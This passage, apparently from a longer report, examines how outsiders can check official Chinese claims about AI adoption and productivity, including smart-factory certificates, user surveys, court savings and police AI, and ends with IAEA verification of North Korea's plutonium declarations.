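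Some of the certificates may reflect real improvements, because a firm that wants the label may buy equipment to qualify for it. To distinguish these from certificates for equipment a plant already had, an outsider would need to know when each plant installed the technology it was certified for. Without those dates, the rise from 1,200 to over 10,000 does not measure how fast Chinese factories are modernising.

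Several innocent explanations could account for the suspicious-looking jump from "over 9,000" to "over 10,000" in two weeks. "Over 9,000" could have meant 9,900, a new batch may have arrived, or Wang may have included the higher levels, which would add more than 500.

The certificates are also weak evidence of AI use at the lowest level. According to Xinhua, a basic smart factory must have industrial software, real-time data collection and automated key processes, but only some "intelligence exploration in certain aspects". The figure of 56,000 basic factories is therefore not a count of factories that run on AI. Wang said that factories at the advanced level widely used AI in quality inspection, production monitoring and fault diagnosis, but he did not give a share.

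### The same question in the United States

American surveys show how widely honest adoption figures can differ. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025.

| Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms of all sizes, surveyed by the Census Bureau | The firm used AI in some business function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms |
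| Individuals | They use generative AI for work | 41% of workers |
| Senior executives, surveyed by the Atlanta Fed | The firm has adopted AI | 78% of workers are at such a firm |

Most of the spread in reported adoption rates comes from whether each survey counts firms or workers. About 95 per cent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more employ 56 per cent of workers and use AI the most. Suppose an economy has 95 small firms and five large ones, and 10 per cent of the small firms and 80 per cent of the large ones use AI. Then 13.5 per cent of firms use it, but if the large firms employ 70 per cent of workers, 59 per cent of workers are at a firm that uses AI.

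The wording of a survey question also affects the reported rate. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". When it changed this to "in any of its business functions", the rate for manufacturers rose by 7.5 points, or 159 per cent, which implies an increase from about 5 to about 12 per cent. A factory where only the accountants use a chatbot could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

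These American results make the spread in Chinese figures much less suspicious. The highest American rate is 4.3 times the lowest, while the NDRC's 80 per cent is about 2.7 times the ministry's 30 per cent. Suppose a gap as wide as the Chinese one appears 70 per cent of the time when honest agencies lack a common definition, and 80 per cent of the time when agencies manipulate their figures. The likelihood ratio is then 1.14, so an analyst who began with a 20 per cent probability of manipulation should raise it to only about 22 per cent.

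Unlike the NDRC, the American agencies publish their questions, samples and weights, so Allen could explain most of the spread. Nobody can do this for the NDRC's 80 per cent figure. That is a good reason to give the figure little weight when estimating AI use, but it doesn't show that the figure is false.

A rate of about a third for Chinese manufacturers also looks plausible because it falls within the range of American figures. The 12 per cent for American manufacturers of all sizes is too low a comparison, since China's figure leaves out the smallest firms. According to the Minneapolis Fed, 30 per cent of American firms with at least 250 employees use AI, against 17 per cent of those with fewer than 20. The New York Fed (2026) surveyed businesses in its region in August, and about half of the manufacturers said they used AI, up from 26 per cent a year earlier, according to an extract on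 Human Progress.

Allen mentions another bias that probably affects both countries. Executives may feel pressure to report AI use because investors and boards expect it. Chinese managers may feel similar pressure from local officials, who have AI Plus targets to meet.

### Asking people directly

An outsider who distrusts official rates can commission a survey, but the people easiest to reach are also the most likely to use AI. CNNIC counted 1.125 billion internet users at the end of 2025, about 80 per cent of the population, and 602 million users of generative AI, or 42.8 per cent of the population. If both numbers are right, 53.5 per cent of respondents to an accurate online survey should use AI. The rate would be higher in a survey of city office workers, because 85.1 per cent of urban residents are online, compared with 69.5 per cent of rural residents.

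Online samples probably overstate adoption, so a private online survey that found 75 per cent would neither confirm nor contradict the official figure of 42.8 per cent. A result of 35 per cent would be strong evidence that the official figure was too high, provided both used the same definition of adoption. A survey that asked about use in the past week could find 35 per cent even if the official figure were correct.

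People in autocracies may also give cautious answers. A question about chatbot use is harmless for most Chinese respondents, so caution should matter less than it does for questions about political leaders. But people who use blocked foreign services may deny it, and employees whose factory has promised officials that it uses AI may exaggerate.

Survey researchers can use a list experiment to partly get around respondents' reluctance to admit using foreign chatbots. Half of the respondents see a list of four harmless activities and say only how many they have done. The other half see the same list with "used a foreign chatbot" added. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.3, the difference of 0.2 implies that about 20 per cent have used one, and no individual has had to admit it. But with 1,000 people in each half and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error is about 9 points either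 way.

Another approach is to ask workers and firms separately. *From Exposure to Adoption*, a 2026 study of generative AI in European workplaces, finds that their answers can differ without anyone lying. In it, Slovenian firms report about as much AI use as German and Austrian ones, yet Slovenian workers report roughly half as much. Some AI runs in the background, where workers don't notice it. In other places, workers report more AI use than firms do because they use chatbots their managers don't know about. So if a Chinese factory reports AI on its production line and its workers report none, that is weak evidence of a false claim, unless the firm says its staff use the system themselves.

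### The 602 million users

CNNIC's count of generative-AI users is the best documented of the Chinese adoption figures. CNNIC telephones randomly generated numbers in all 31 provincial-level regions, interviews people aged six and over, and weights the answers to match official population data. It counts anyone who used a generative-AI product or service in the past six months as a user. It reports a margin of error of 0.64 percentage points for its main percentages but no response rate. People who agree to a telephone interview may differ from those who refuse.

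The same survey also reports that some online services lost users between December 2024 and December 2025. Online education fell from 355 million users to 327 million, online literature from 575 million to 526 million, and online travel booking from 548 million to 515 million. A body that inflated every series would not have published these declines. However, officials have less reason to inflate figures for online novels than for AI, so this is only moderate evidence that the AI figure was not inflated.

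The definition of "user" is so broad that the word may suggest heavier use than it should. It covers both a pensioner who once asked a phone's built-in assistant to write a birthday greeting and a programmer who uses a model all day. About 41 per cent of users have used such assistants. People who use them spend an average of 5.7 minutes a month on them, according to data that CNNIC takes from the private firm QuestMobile.

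QuestMobile's data also allow an estimate of regular users. Its figures, reported by TechNode (2026), show 499 million monthly active users of dedicated AI apps in May 2026, up 85.4 per cent in a year, which implies about 269 million in May 2025. A figure for December 2025 can be worked out from CNNIC's report. Total time spent in AI-generation apps rose by 510 million hours, or 176.7 per cent, in the year to that month, so it must have reached about 800 million hours. The average user of a dedicated AI app spent 143.2 minutes. If both numbers cover the same apps:

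> 800 million hours × 60 ÷ 143.2 minutes per user ≈ 335 million monthly users

| Period | Official users (any use in six months) | Monthly users of AI apps | Monthly users as a share of official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 515 million | about 269 million | 52% |
| End of 2025 | 602 million | about 335 million | 56% |
| Mid-2026 | over 700 million | 499 million | about 71% |

(China Daily (2025) reported the official figure for mid-2025.)

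At the end of 2025, about 335 million people in China opened a dedicated AI app in a given month, a little over half of the 602 million AI users in the official figure. The two numbers are compatible, because some people use AI only once in six months and 14 per cent of CNNIC's users rely on websites, phone assistants or other tools instead of AI apps. The lower number is the better estimate of how many people used AI regularly. Even regular use was light. In May 2026 the average app user spent 183 minutes a month, or about six minutes a day.

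QuestMobile is only partly an independent check, because it is a Chinese company subject to the same state and CNNIC uses its data. But its customers pay it to count app users, and they would soon lose interest in counts that did not match what they saw in their own businesses.

The latest official figure deserves more caution. 王 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, reports that CNNIC put the number of users above 700 million by mid-2026, over half the population, and describes this as a calculated estimate. According to 央视新闻's account of the same report, 76.0 per cent of users ask AI questions, 47.8 per cent use it for pictures or video, 37.6 per cent for text and 32.5 per cent for work summaries or slides. These percentages are identical to those for December 2025. All four are unlikely to have stayed the same to the decimal point while the number of users grew by about 100 million, so CNNIC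 probably reused the earlier answers. The 700 million may therefore be partly an extrapolation.

*我国生成式人工智能用户规模超6亿人 日均词元调用量达140万亿* (欧阳, 2026) reports that in November another state research body still put the number of users at over 600 million. That body probably used the December 2025 survey. The article also says that Chinese AI services process 140 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, but this total can't confirm the number of users. Divided among 600 million people, it comes to over 230,000 tokens each per day, far more than anyone could read or write in six minutes. Most of the tokens must come from software that calls AI models automatically, and a few thousand companies could raise the total without any new people using AI.

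### What foreign platforms can record

Companies that run AI services have records of what people do, so their data avoids the false or forgetful answers that surveys can get. For example, *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of companies that use ChatGPT, found that early-career workers send many more messages than senior ones. It also notes that surveys, unlike these records, can reach people who don't use AI.

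Three American companies publish data on AI use by country. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic gives use of its Claude models per 100,000 working-age people, OpenAI only ranks countries by their use of ChatGPT, and Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI. Microsoft's estimate looks closest to an adoption rate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it comes largely from anonymised data on Windows users, which Microsoft adjusts for computer ownership and AI use on phones.

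In China, most of Microsoft's estimate would have to come from that adjustment. CNNIC found that 99.6 per cent of Chinese internet users go online by phone, but only 32.5 per cent by desktop computer and 31.2 per cent by laptop. Suppose Microsoft's data implied that 10 per cent of working-age people used AI on a computer. If two people used AI only on a phone for every one who used it on a computer, the national rate would be 30 per cent. If four did, it would be 50 per cent. Microsoft would have to get that ratio from another source, perhaps the same surveys that an outsider wants to check.

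Data from OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly useless for checking AI adoption in China, since neither company offers its chatbot there. China Daily cites a CNNIC survey in which more than 90 per cent of users chose Chinese models first. Usage records from foreign chatbots would show almost no AI use in China, although Doubao, a Chinese app, had 382 million monthly users in May 2026. Chinese companies hold the useful logs, and outsiders can't audit them.

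Platform data is more useful for the United Arab Emirates because people there can use the American services. The *International AI Safety Report* puts adoption at over 50 per cent in the UAE and Singapore, compared with under 10 per cent in many poorer countries. An Emirati official who claimed 55 per cent would have some outside support. That support would be weaker if the claim covered all residents. Windows computer owners are more likely to do office work than construction work, and adjusting for computer ownership may not fully correct for that. Microsoft also sells AI services, so it has a commercial interest in high adoption figures.

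An outsider can also estimate adoption from the jobs people do. Murugan and colleagues score each occupation by how much of its work AI could speed up, then average the scores across a country's workforce. Singapore, with many managers and office workers, scores 0.37, and Burundi, where most people farm, scores 0.14. They found that a country scoring 0.10 higher has a generative-AI adoption rate about 19 points higher on Microsoft's measure. Suppose a government reports 60 per cent adoption in a country that scores 0.27. Singapore scores 0.10 higher and its rate is a little over 50 per cent, so one would expect a rate in the low 30s. The government would need a good explanation for the difference, such as a free national chatbot.

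This check isn't available for China or Saudi Arabia, because the international employment data that Murugan and colleagues use lack detailed occupational figures for them. The data lack these figures for Canada too, so their absence is not a sign of concealment. Russia does have the occupational data, and its economy scores high. But OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in Russia either, so an official Russian adoption rate far above what their records show would not be suspicious. An outsider would do better to compare the official rate with the rate predicted from Russia's mix of jobs, though the Russian state also supplies the data on jobs.

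## Checking claims about what AI has achieved

Even an accurate adoption rate does not measure what AI has achieved, because a firm can use AI every day and gain nothing from it. In February 2025 China's industry ministry published average results for 230 "excellence-level" smart factories, the highest level that any factory held at the time. Xinhua reported that their product development cycles were 28.4 per cent shorter, their production efficiency was 22.3 per cent higher and their defect rates were 50.2 per cent lower, but gave no baseline, period or method.

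### What a credible estimate needs

The ministry may have compared each factory with its own past or with ordinary factories. A comparison with the past includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. A factory whose efficiency rises by 5 per cent a year without AI gains 21.6 per cent in four years, nearly all of the reported 22.3 per cent. A comparison with ordinary factories may partly measure good management, because well-run firms were probably more efficient before they installed AI and are also more likely to earn a certificate.

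Researchers usually combine the two comparisons:

> estimated effect = change in factories with AI − change in similar factories without AI

Suppose efficiency rises from 100 to 122 in factories with AI and from 100 to 115 in similar factories without it. The estimated effect of AI is then 7 points rather than the full 22. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed at the same pace without AI. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether efficiency in the two groups moved together in the years before the first group adopted AI.

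As with Sany's Beijing factory, even a good comparison may not separate AI's contribution from that of other equipment. The 230 factories had an average of fewer than nine "advanced scenarios" each, and the total of nearly 2,000 included smart warehousing and digital design as well as AI quality inspection.

How officials average the results also matters. Suppose two factories have the same number of workers, and output per worker doubles from 100 to 200 in one and halves from 200 to 100 in the other. Their combined output is unchanged, yet the average of +100 and −50 per cent is a gain of 25 per cent.

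### Choosing the factories that did well

Picking only successful factories can produce a large average gain even if AI does nothing. If ten factories installed a useless AI system, their efficiency would still change for other reasons, such as winning a big order or losing a good manager. The changes might be −20, −12, −8, −4, 0, 0, 4, 8, 12 and 20 per cent, which average zero. If officials certified only the best three, the certified factories would show an average gain of 13.3 per cent.

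The effect grows when officials choose from a larger pool. If changes in efficiency follow a normal distribution around zero, the expected average among the best performers is

> average gain = σ × φ(z) / p

σ is the standard deviation of the changes, *p* is the share of factories chosen, *z* is the cut-off in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. If the best 230 of 10,000 factories are chosen, *p* is 2.3 per cent and their average change is about 2.37σ. If σ is 10 per cent, the useless system appears to raise efficiency by 23.7 per cent, slightly more than the ministry reported.

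The real selection was probably less extreme. According to Xinhua, the ministry ranks factories by how mature and well integrated their technology is, and Xinhua does not mention results among the criteria. But firms with poor results have less reason to seek a certificate, and officials have less reason to grant one.

The ministry could test for this by publishing results for the same 230 factories again. Gains that came from luck would fade. In the ten-factory example, the three winners should show no further gain the next year, and probably a fall if their big orders were temporary. The ministry has since publicised results from a newer, smaller group, the flagship factories.

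Results from single firms have the same problem, since somebody chose which firm to feature. *AI emerges as new growth engine for China's industries* (2026), a Xinhua article, quotes a manager at the transformer maker TBEA who credits an "intelligent system" with cutting development cycles by 21 per cent and raising efficiency by 40 per cent. The system covers simulation, scheduling, execution and monitoring, and the manager did not say how much of the improvement came from AI.

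Such figures can also leave out costs. In Xinhua's *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026), the manager of a metal-parts factory in Qingdao says an AI programming system shortened development of new orders by about a week, and that fewer defects save over 3 million yuan a year. But 80 people first spent a year collecting and cleaning technical drawings. If each worker cost the firm 100,000 yuan that year, the preparation cost 8 million, and the savings from fewer defects would take about two and a half years to cover it.

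### Selling AI hardware and gaining from AI

Official statements about AI and economic growth often concern hardware sales. At a press conference in October 2026, the industry ministry said electronics manufacturers' value added had grown by 15.8 per cent in the first three quarters. Their profits had more than doubled in the first eight months, an increase that made up 62 per cent of profit growth at larger industrial firms. China Daily's *Policy to spur next-gen smart plants* (2026) called AI "the main driver". The evidence was a list of new AI phones and computers, and a fourfold rise in investment in printed circuit boards, driven by servers and data centres.

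The sales show that customers wanted the hardware, but not that it helped them. If a carmaker spends 100 million yuan on servers, the electronics industry records the same revenue whether the servers halve the carmaker's defects or sit idle.

The headline of China Daily's *AI adoption powering industrial profit growth* (2026) credits AI adoption for the growth. In the article, Yu Weining of the National Bureau of Statistics attributes the surge in chip profits to the growing use of AI, demand for computing power and higher prices. The higher prices are a cost to the firms that use AI. Electronics contributed 9.3 percentage points of the 17.6 per cent rise in industrial profits from January to July, while profits fell by 20.4 per cent at carmakers, 7.6 per cent at makers of electrical machinery and 51.2 per cent at iron and steel producers.

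Falling profits do not prove that AI failed in those industries, because weak demand can hide a real gain and competition can force firms to pass it on to customers as lower prices. The profit figures are evidence about firms that sell AI hardware, but an outsider can learn almost nothing from them about firms that use it.

### Savings from "smart courts"

Some claims about public services are easier to trace because the officials responsible published a document that outsiders can read. In 2022, Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post article *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that AI had cut judges' workload by over a third and, between 2019 and 2021, had saved citizens 1.7 billion working hours and society more than 300 billion yuan. The source was *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), a paper in a journal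 run by the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

In the paper, Xu and colleagues instead credit the whole "Smart Court" project, which links tens of thousands of information systems and includes online filing, remote hearings and shared databases as well as AI. They claim a fall of more than 30 per cent in judges' clerical work, which is only part of a judge's job.

The paper puts the time saved at 200,000 person-years. That equals the newspaper's 1.7 billion hours only if a person-year counts all 8,760 hours in a year. At 2,000 working hours a year, the saving is 400 million hours. The English version of the paper also describes the 200,000 person-years as travel costs, but the Chinese original describes them as time.

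Xu and colleagues don't show how they calculated their figure of 302.4 billion yuan. Dividing it by 200,000 person-years gives about 1.5 million yuan per person-year, far more than most litigants earn, so most of the money must represent something other than their time. Two earlier statements from the same court system give some idea of the scale. China Daily's *Online lawsuit system saves time, money for litigants* (2018) covers savings in 2017, and Cao's *Litigants, judicial system benefiting from online case filing system* (2021) covers those in 2020.

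| Period | Services covered | Money saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Online filing, a legal hotline and other platforms | 550 million yuan | 46.7 million hours |
| 2020 | Online filing | 1.6 billion yuan | 4.86 million hours |
| 2019–2021, yearly average | The whole Smart Court | about 101 billion yuan | about 67,000 person-years |

The yearly average in the paper is about 63 times the saving reported for online filing in 2020. Both figures come from Xu Jianfeng, who directs the Supreme People's Court's information centre and is the paper's lead author. The figures are compatible because the Smart Court also handles mediation, hearings and enforcement. But online filing accounts for less than 2 per cent of the yearly average, and readers cannot tell which services make up the rest.

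Even the two narrower figures are hard to reconcile. The 2017 figure gives savings of about 24 yuan and two hours for each of 22.5 million avoided visits, while the 2020 figure gives about 160 yuan and half an hour for each of 10 million online filings. The hours may differ because the 2020 figure covers only time spent in court, while the 2017 figure includes the journey.

The pandemic makes it harder to estimate what would have happened without the online system. Courts could not hold many hearings in person in 2020 and 2021, so some litigants would have waited longer instead of travelling. The estimated saving in travel is therefore too high, and the total leaves out the benefit of quicker hearings.

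Xu and colleagues were assessing a project that Xu helped to run, with money from a national research programme. They did publish one unflattering result, that the national index of Smart Court construction fell from 88 in 2020 to 84 in 2021, which they attribute to stricter criteria. Officials may also believe the claims they make. *Smart courts, smart justice?*, a Leiden University dissertation, describes a widespread conviction among China's ruling elite that automation makes justice more scientific and therefore fairer.

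The goals are as vague as the measurements. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court called for AI to reduce judges' routine work "significantly" by 2025 and "greatly" by 2030, but gave no numbers. Nearly any reduction could count as meeting these goals, and the courts that must meet them also run the systems that record the work.

An outsider can sometimes test a claim by working out what else would have to be true. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), an AI system introduced in Shenzhen's courts in 2023 cut the time needed to prepare documents from an hour to under five minutes. The city's 1,173 judges handle over 700,000 cases a year, or about 600 each. If each case needs one such document, the system would save each judge about 550 hours a year, more than a quarter of a 2,000-hour working year. Cases should then finish noticeably sooner, or the courts should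 need fewer staff. If neither happened, the five-minute figure probably excludes the time a judge spends checking the draft, or the system handles only a few simple documents.

### Prosecutors and police

China's prosecutors give more detail about what their software produces. By November 2024 they had built over 6,000 data models to look for failures in law enforcement and the courts. The models flagged more than 600,000 possible leads, which produced 140,000 formal cases and recovered over 10 billion yuan, according to CGTN. That is an average of about 71,000 yuan per case. Because the number of leads is published, outsiders can see that only about 23 per cent became formal cases. It is unclear how many of the 140,000 cases prosecutors would have found through complaints or ordinary inspections.

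Police technology was less capable than its reputation suggested, at least in the 2010s. *Global AI Ethics* (2019), a review of research and reporting, mentions a widely told story about facial recognition picking a suspect out of a concert crowd of 60,000. It also cites New York Times reporting that the police's smart glasses worked only if a person stood still for several seconds. Billboards that displayed jaywalkers' faces relied on people sorting through photographs by hand.

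Facial recognition has improved since then, so these examples are poor evidence about Chinese police today. They do show a motive for exaggeration that factories lack, since a camera may deter people who believe it can recognise them, even if it can't. The review notes a similar temptation in the United States, where the government exaggerated how many terrorist attacks the National Security Agency's surveillance had prevented.

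### Measuring an effect without official results

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined purchasing records, news reports of unrest, and weather data to estimate the effects of police AI in China. They did not use official figures on its success.

The purchasing records came from a finance ministry database of nearly 3 million government contracts issued between 2013 and 2019. Beraja and colleagues matched the suppliers with a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. GDELT recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020.

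They first tested whether unrest leads local police to buy AI:

> AI purchases next quarter = β × unrest this quarter + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

The prefecture and quarter effects serve the same purpose as the country and year effects in Martinez's study of night-time lights. The controls include local GDP, population and government revenue. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and much more just after it, which suggests that officials were reacting to it.

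Places with more unrest might still differ from others in ways that the controls miss. Beraja and colleagues therefore used only the part of unrest that they could predict from the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can keep people off the streets, and the police can't control either. They started with 18 weather measures, whose effects could depend on whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted local unrest. With this method, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

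Whether the AI works is harder to establish. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether the same favourable weather produced less unrest in places that already had more police AI:

> unrest = *a* × police AI + *b* × favourable weather + *c* × (favourable weather × police AI) + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls + error

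The estimates were 0.92 for *b* and −0.23 for *c*. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where police AI was one standard deviation above average, the increase was 0.69, a quarter smaller. A similar rise in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect of the weather by more than half, but cameras alone had no such effect.

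Better-governed places might both buy more AI and have less unrest. If so, AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies should also appear to reduce unrest, but Beraja and colleagues found no significant effect. Past unrest and local leaders' promotion prospects did not explain the result either.

The estimate is imprecise. In the main version, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from almost nothing to about half. The variation in unrest is also less accidental than the use of weather suggests, because weather predicted local unrest well only in combination with unrest elsewhere. The most serious doubt is that the unrest data come from the news. If police who buy AI also become better at stopping reports of protests, measured unrest falls while actual unrest does not. Beraja and colleagues partly answer this objection by noting that censors have generally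 not targeted local unrest, and that their results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

The researchers also found that, within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a supplier had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and was three times as likely to start exporting. The software counts come from the industry ministry's register. The researchers checked it against the prospectus that the AI company MegVii filed for a Hong Kong share listing, and all 103 products in the prospectus were in the register.

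American and British public research funders and a Harvard research initiative supported the authors, so they had no obvious financial interest in showing that Chinese police AI works. The method depends on China continuing to publish its contracts, and the study did not measure crime. For a similar study of AI in hospitals, researchers would need the dates of purchases, an outcome that someone outside the health ministry records, and a reason why some hospitals got AI earlier that is unrelated to their quality.

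### What firms say they have gained

Most independent evidence on productivity comes from asking managers. In September 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, published a study of Chinese firms with a team from Renmin University in Beijing. Its lead author, ILO chief macroeconomist Ekkehard Ernst, discussed it with the Chinese news outlet Yicai (第一财经). *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity* (Zhang, 2025) and *As Chinese Firms Crank Up AI Adoption ROI Remains Elusive* (Zhang, 2026) report on the consultancy Accenture's annual survey of large Chinese companies. Deloitte China, another consultancy, produced the *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) with the University of Hong Kong (HKU). For comparison, NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) summarises a survey in four open economies.

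| Survey | Who answered | Who ran or funded it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO, 2026 | 21 Chinese firms and 1,591 workers | A UN agency and a Chinese state university | Most firms could not say how much productivity they had gained |
| Accenture, 2025 | 163 Chinese firms | Accenture, which sells AI consulting | 9% gained significant value |
| Accenture, 2026 | 160 Chinese firms | Accenture | 14% gained significant value |
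| Deloitte China and HKU, 2026 | Over 100 executives in mainland China and Hong Kong | A consultancy that sells AI advice, and a university | 45% said AI projects fell short of expectations, and 9% of projects lost money |
| NBER, 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Three central banks and a university, with funding from a British research council, an American foundation and a Stanford programme | 89% saw no effect on labour productivity |

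Accenture counts a firm as successful if its production efficiency rose by over 10 per cent, or its revenue or profit by over 5 per cent. The rise from 9 to 14 per cent is from about 15 firms to about 22, which could easily be chance. Consultancies also benefit from finding that most firms struggle with AI, because those firms are potential customers. Their figures are probably biased in the opposite direction to the ministry's, so an outsider can reasonably treat the two sets as rough bounds.

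Accenture's results are compatible with the ministry's figure of 22.3 per cent if the 230 smart factories belong to the successful minority, but they are hard to reconcile with that being a typical gain.

The ILO study found large gains on particular tasks. At one insurer, 300 customer-service workers went from handling 6,000 items a day to 15,000, and at another, hiring time fell from 30 days to 13. Ernst said firms could measure such tasks quite precisely but mostly lacked rigorous measures for a team or a whole company. A company's overall gain can be much smaller than its gain on one task. If a task takes up 5 per cent of a firm's working time and AI makes it two and a half times as fast, the firm saves 3 per cent of its working time.

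Xinhua's November article on manufacturing reported only one finding from the ILO study, that efficiency had risen by 20 to 30 per cent at "some" Chinese manufacturers. It left out the finding that most firms in the study had no systematic way to assess their gains. The figure may be accurate for the manufacturers it describes, but readers needed the second finding to judge how far to generalise from it.

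In the survey of open economies, about 69 per cent of firms used AI, but executives estimated that it had raised productivity by an average of only 0.29 per cent over three years. They expected a further 1.4 per cent over the next three. The survey ended in January 2026 and AI systems have improved a great deal since, so current gains are probably larger. The ILO's *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026) reviews evidence from seven countries, not including China. It concludes that productivity gains are real but uneven and often unverified, with workers reporting that AI saves them a few per cent of their hours.

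Researchers could go further with companies listed on a stock exchange, because auditors check their accounts. They could compare how profit or output per worker changed after a firm adopted AI with the change over the same period at similar firms that had not. The date of adoption is less reliable because it usually comes from the company's own reports. A company that claims to use AI only to please investors would be counted as a user, making AI's effect look smaller than it is.

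### Jobs

The surveys contain even less information about jobs. Ernst told 第一财经 that AI had not visibly changed total employment or pushed up unemployment, but warned that young people were at risk because AI can easily take over many entry-level tasks. Earlier in 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that Ernst thought worries about AI's effect on youth employment were misplaced. Ernst compared China's 16.1 per cent jobless rate for people aged 16 to 24 with rates above 20 per cent in some European countries.

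That comparison makes China look better than it should because China's rate leaves out students. The unemployment rate also does not separate the effects of AI from those of a weak economy. A young graduate may be out of work because a company replaced junior staff with software or because it stopped hiring altogether.

Forecasts of job losses often measure something other than the number of jobs expected to disappear. According to The Next Web's *China’s state-run Workers’ Daily calls for a ‘dam’ to protect labour rights*, Citigroup estimated that AI could displace 70 million Chinese workers and that 9.6 per cent of jobs were at high risk. Seventy million is 9.6 per cent of about 730 million, which is roughly China's whole workforce. The estimate therefore seems to count jobs that AI could do rather than those firms are expected to cut.

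Job advertisements show where demand for AI skills is growing. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) puts AI jobs at 6.4 per cent of Chinese postings in 2025, and finds that the government and public sector overtook technology, media and telecoms as the sector with the highest share. This may reflect the AI Plus policy as much as commercial demand. Advertisements also omit jobs that firms decided not to advertise.

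The Next Web reports that Chinese companies are already quietly making small layoffs as they look for gains from AI. These layoffs would barely show up in national totals. To find them, researchers would need each firm's payroll by age and occupation before and after it adopted AI. China's tax and social insurance offices probably hold much of this information, but outsiders cannot freely use it.

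## How international bodies check what states declare

Researchers who checked growth, pollution or computing capacity from outside had to work with what a government published or could not hide. But some agreements on nuclear material, economic statistics, oil output and greenhouse gases require governments to send figures to an international body that can question them.

### Nuclear material: North Korea's plutonium

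Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body. Its inspectors must verify that each declaration is correct and complete, as UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020) explains. A declaration is correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if it leaves nothing out. If a state declares 10 kilograms of plutonium, inspectors can check correctness by weighing it, but to check completeness they must look for plutonium that is not on the list.

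North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but submitted its first declaration only in May 1992. It said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, in a single operation in 1990, using a few damaged fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and separating it chemically leaves radioactive waste.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where technicians handle freshly purified plutonium. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, describes how laboratories used the wipes to date the work. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows how old the separated plutonium is:

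> americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 = 2^(years since separation ÷ 14.3) − 1

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about 5 per cent one year after plutonium is separated, 10 per cent after two years and 16 per cent after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, all the samples should have shown a ratio of about 10 per cent in mid-1992. The IAEA's results instead pointed to three operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

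The traces of plutonium in the declared waste also contained a different share of plutonium-240 from the declared plutonium. The shares should have matched if both had come from the same fuel. In a briefing that the IAEA (1993) published, its director general, Hans Blix, told the UN Security Council that the two were "like two gloves which don't match". Some plutonium and some waste must therefore have gone undeclared.

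North Korea answered that waste from an experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove box measurements.

The samples showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared, but not whether the difference was grams or kilograms. Albright cites estimates of 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or two weapons, but warns that they may be too high because nobody wanted to underestimate the amount. The volume of waste could have narrowed the range. Blix said that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so 100 grams would leave about 20 cubic metres and 6 kilograms about 1,200. A few kilograms of plutonium fit in a fist-sized space, but the waste from separating them needs a large store.

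American satellite images showed two likely storage sites near the separation plant. Someone had covered one with earth and planted trees on it. The other was a two-storey building, and earth piled around it hid the lower floor. Inspectors who had visited the building in September 1992 had seen only one storey.

The IAEA asked to take samples at both sites, but North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a "special inspection", which the safeguards agreement allows when a state's information is inadequate. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's board found it in breach of the safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the board found that North Korea had denied access and that the agency therefore could not verify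 that no material had gone to weapons. The board did not have to prove that North Korea had hidden plutonium.

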